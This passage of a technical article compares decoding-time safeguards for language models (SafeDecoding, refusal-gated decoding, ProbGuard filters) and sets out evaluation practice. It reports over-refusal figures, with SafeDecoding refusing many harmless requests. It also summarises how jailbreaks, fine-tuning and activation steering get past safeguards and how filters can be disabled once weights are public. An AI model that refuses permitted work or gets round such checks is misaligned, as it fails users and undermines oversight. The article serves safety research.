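and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\alpha = 3$, the formula exaggerates any disagreement between the two models. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 20%, and the expert gives them 45% and 40%. The formula gives 15% and 80%, so a refusal becomes the likely opening. On a harmless request the two models should mostly agree, so little changes. Ordinary decoding takes over from the third token.

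Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Vicuna 7B, a model with weak safety training, in 40–100% of attempts. SafeDecoding reduced this to 0–9% and increased the time per token by 7%. Any answer containing a stock refusal phrase was counted as safe, even if it opened with a refusal and then complied. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 250 responses did this, which is a natural weakness of a method that changes only two tokens. However, GPT-4's harm ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, also fell from 3.6–4.9 to 1.1–1.4.

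### Keeping the refusals that greedy decoding gives

Refusal-gated decoding, the method that Howard and colleagues propose, has a narrower aim. It preserves refusals that the model gives under greedy decoding and might lose at a high temperature. It handles each request as follows:

1. The decoder begins a greedy answer and compares the text with a list of refusal openings as it goes.
2. It continues for as long as the text could be a refusal. "I" passes because it could become "I cannot", and any text that begins with "I cannot" also passes.
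3. If the text stops matching, the decoder throws it away and samples a new answer at the chosen temperature.
4. If the greedy answer still matches when it ends, the decoder returns it.

The list combines common refusal openings with 2 to 20 that the researchers collected from each model's own refusals. Most answers to harmless requests differ from every opening on the list within a few tokens, so the method adds 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for requests that the model doesn't refuse. Because the decoder discards the greedy text in step 3, those answers have exactly the same distribution as ordinary samples.

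At a temperature of 2, the method raised the average share of greedy refusals that remained refusals under sampling from 91.9% to 98.3% across seven models. It also made repeated attempts much less useful, because a request that the gate catches gets the same refusal every time. The share of refused requests with at least one coherent lapse in ten samples fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%.

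A test on Llama 3.1 8B, also at a temperature of 2, shows how the two methods differ. It uses plainly worded requests, without jailbreaks, from two test sets, JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak.

| | Ordinary sampling | Refusal-gated decoding | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, JailbreakBench | 86.3% | 92.3% | 99.7% |
| Harmless requests answered, JailbreakBench | 88.1% | 86.4% | 33.9% |
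| Harmful requests refused, WildJailbreak | 71.9% | 75.7% | 93.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 93.0% | 91.9% | 70.9% |

With SafeDecoding, the model refused more harmful requests but also many more harmless ones. This may be partly because the only available expert model was a version of Llama 3, not Llama 3.1.

Refusal-gated decoding is limited by the model's greedy answers. If the greedy answer is harmful, the gate lets the request through, and if the model needlessly refuses a harmless request, the gate preserves that refusal. The gate also misses refusals with unusual openings, which made up about 20% of Qwen 2.5 7B's greedy refusals, although most of the samples in those cases were still refusals. It does not prevent harmful samples for requests that the model answers harmlessly under greedy decoding but sometimes answers harmfully when sampled. At a temperature of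 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the samples for such requests were harmful.

### Checking an answer after ten tokens

An output filter does not depend on the model refusing, but it has to detect harm. Most filters label text as safe or unsafe, which is difficult early in an answer because the same opening can lead to a safe or an unsafe answer. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter to estimate the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe.

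To create the training data, they stop a model after 5 to 15 tokens and sample 16 different continuations from that point at temperature 1. A judge model labels each finished answer, and the unsafe share becomes the target $c$. If four of the 16 are unsafe, $c$ is 0.25. The filter's own estimate $\hat{c}$ then has to minimise

$$-\big[c \log \hat{c} + (1-c) \log (1-\hat{c})\big]$$

which is smallest when $\hat{c} = c$. The target is thus a small measurement of the learned distribution, like the per-query risk but starting from a partial answer. It describes sampling at temperature 1, so the estimates may be less accurate for a service that uses a different decoder.

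ProbGuard is a filter that receives the 50 most probable candidates, with their probabilities, for each token written so far. If the model wrote "I" but "Sure" was almost as probable, the filter can take this into account. It does not need the model's internal state, so one filter can serve several models.

The probabilities contribute less than this design suggests. In one test on Qwen3 8B, ProbGuard's average squared error was 0.0141, compared with 0.1151 for the best existing filter. But a version that received only the chosen tokens had an error of 0.0159, so most of the improvement came from training on sampled continuations. This makes sense because a model's next tokens depend on the text already written, not on the alternatives it didn't choose. Those alternatives can help the filter only by indicating what kind of model produced the text. They helped more when the filter was applied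 to Llama 3 8B, where the error was 0.0227 with the probabilities and 0.0286 without them.

Huang and colleagues attacked Qwen3 8B with six jailbreak methods and 200 harmful requests. Their reported percentages work out to 550 successes in 1,200 attempts without a filter, and nine when ProbGuard could stop the answer after ten tokens. A version of ProbGuard with 0.6 billion parameters let 34 attempts through and ran almost three times as fast. All the requests were harmful, so these figures do not measure how often the filter would interrupt a harmless answer.

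### What a 99% filter leaves

Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day and, on average, 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A filter that catches 99% of those 100,000 harmful answers lets 1,000 through each day.

This calculation assumes that the filter's misses are independent of the model's failures, meaning that the filter has the same 1% chance of missing a harmful answer whatever led the model to write it. That may be false, because developers often train models and filters on similar examples of harm, so wording that hides harm from one may also hide it from the other.

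In the ProbGuard experiments, a filter's miss rate depended heavily on the kind of attack. Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, missed about 4% of the successful attacks by one automatic jailbreak method, GCG, and 15% of those by another, AdvPrompter. ShieldGemma, another filter, missed about 31% of the successful GCG attacks and 6% of the successful AdvPrompter attacks. Both filters checked only the first ten tokens of each answer, so they would probably do better on complete answers.

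In the example, suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 harmful answers involve a disguise that gets past the filter half the time. The filter then misses 2,500 of these and 1% of the other 95,000, so 3,450 harmful answers reach users. The filter would still score 99% on a test set without that disguise. A second filter that also catches 99% would reduce the original 1,000 misses to ten if the two filters' misses were independent, but it would catch none of them if both filters missed the same answers.

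Developers also need to decide how many false alarms to accept. If the filter wrongly blocks one harmless answer in 1,000, it blocks about a million a day, roughly ten times the number of harmful answers it catches. Loosening the filter reduces false alarms but lets more harmful answers through.

Training and filtering can be combined. If training reduced the harm rate to 1 in 100,000, the same filter would let through 100 harmful answers a day instead of 1,000. This assumes that the filter still catches 99% of harmful answers, but the ones the model still produces after training may be the unusual ones that are also hardest for a filter to detect.

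### What happens when the weights are public

Decoders and filters are software separate from the model, so a developer can add, adjust or withdraw them without retraining it, which is useful when a new jailbreak appears. But a developer who publishes the weights loses control of both. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass an added filter. A user could avoid refusal-gated decoding just as easily by running the model with an ordinary decoder.

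Training does travel with the weights. *TamperBench* (2026), a test of how well safeguards survive deliberate changes to a model, therefore concentrates on measures that developers build in before release. They are harder to remove than a filter, but not by a wide margin:

- Fine-tuning can remove them, and *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety.
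- Angell and colleagues made safety-trained models less safe without any training, by adding a fixed set of numbers to their internal activity as they wrote.
- A user can put forgotten information back through the prompt if the model is good at learning from context.

Researchers are trying to make built-in safeguards more durable, with limited success so far. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that later training can never deeply remove what a model has learned. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data looks more promising, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions how much protection this gives. Its experiments suggest that a simple rescaling of some weights, which does not change the model's answers, can remove most of the apparent resistance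 to relearning.

Another objection to training is that it may only move harmful answers into the tail of the distribution, where they are too rare for an ordinary test to find. RULE's results fit this description, since about one answer in 1,000 still leaks, and sampling 128 answers per question exposes leaks on about 4% of the questions. But reducing the leak rate per answer from 29% to 0.1% is a large gain when each question is asked only once, and it requires no safeguard in the decoder. The main danger is treating a clean test as proof that no harmful answers remain.

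When a model's weights are public, decoders and filters can help only if the person running the model wants to run it safely. The developer should therefore count only what training achieves under plain sampling, and should also test how easily fine-tuning reverses it.

### What hosted services let users change

A company that keeps its weights private can rely on all three measures if customers cannot change the decoder. Some companies have been removing that control. Anthropic let customers set either temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. The two newer Gemini models that Schmalbach tested also ignore temperature.

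Customers' control over decoding settings matters because it can affect safety measures such as watermarks. Claude's answers can carry a hidden mark that identifies them as AI-generated. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack this mark if the customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k, presumably because the mark depends on how the system chooses tokens.

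Filters outside the weights also let a company offer different levels of protection. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as having the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 includes classifiers that can stop a request with a refusal. Mythos 5 is available only to approved customers. A safety result for one therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

### What an evaluation should report

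Testers who report a harm rate should describe the system that produced it, including the temperature, any truncation, any scorer or filter, and the version of the serving software. They should also report how many answers they sampled for each request and each rewording of it, and how many of those answers were harmful.

The most informative test to add is one under plain sampling, at temperature 1 with no truncation or filter. If a system gives no harmful answers in 10,000 with its usual decoder but 40 under plain sampling, its safety depends on the decoder. A change of settings, a software fault or a release of the weights could then expose users to harmful answers about 0.4% of the time.

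Neither test can replace the other. Plain sampling may overstate the harm users see, as it does in this example, or understate it if the deployed decoder or scorer favours harmful answers. If a service has a filter, testers should also report results with the filter on and off, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether a low harm rate comes from the model or from a filter that might fail on a different kind of request. They should also report how often the filter flags harmless requests.

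Outside testers often cannot do all of this. If a service ignores the temperature setting and always applies its filter, they can measure only the deployed system. Importance sampling would reduce the number of answers they need, but it requires the model's token probabilities and a less safe version of the model. So for hosted models, the developer has to run the test under plain sampling or give outside testers the access to do so.
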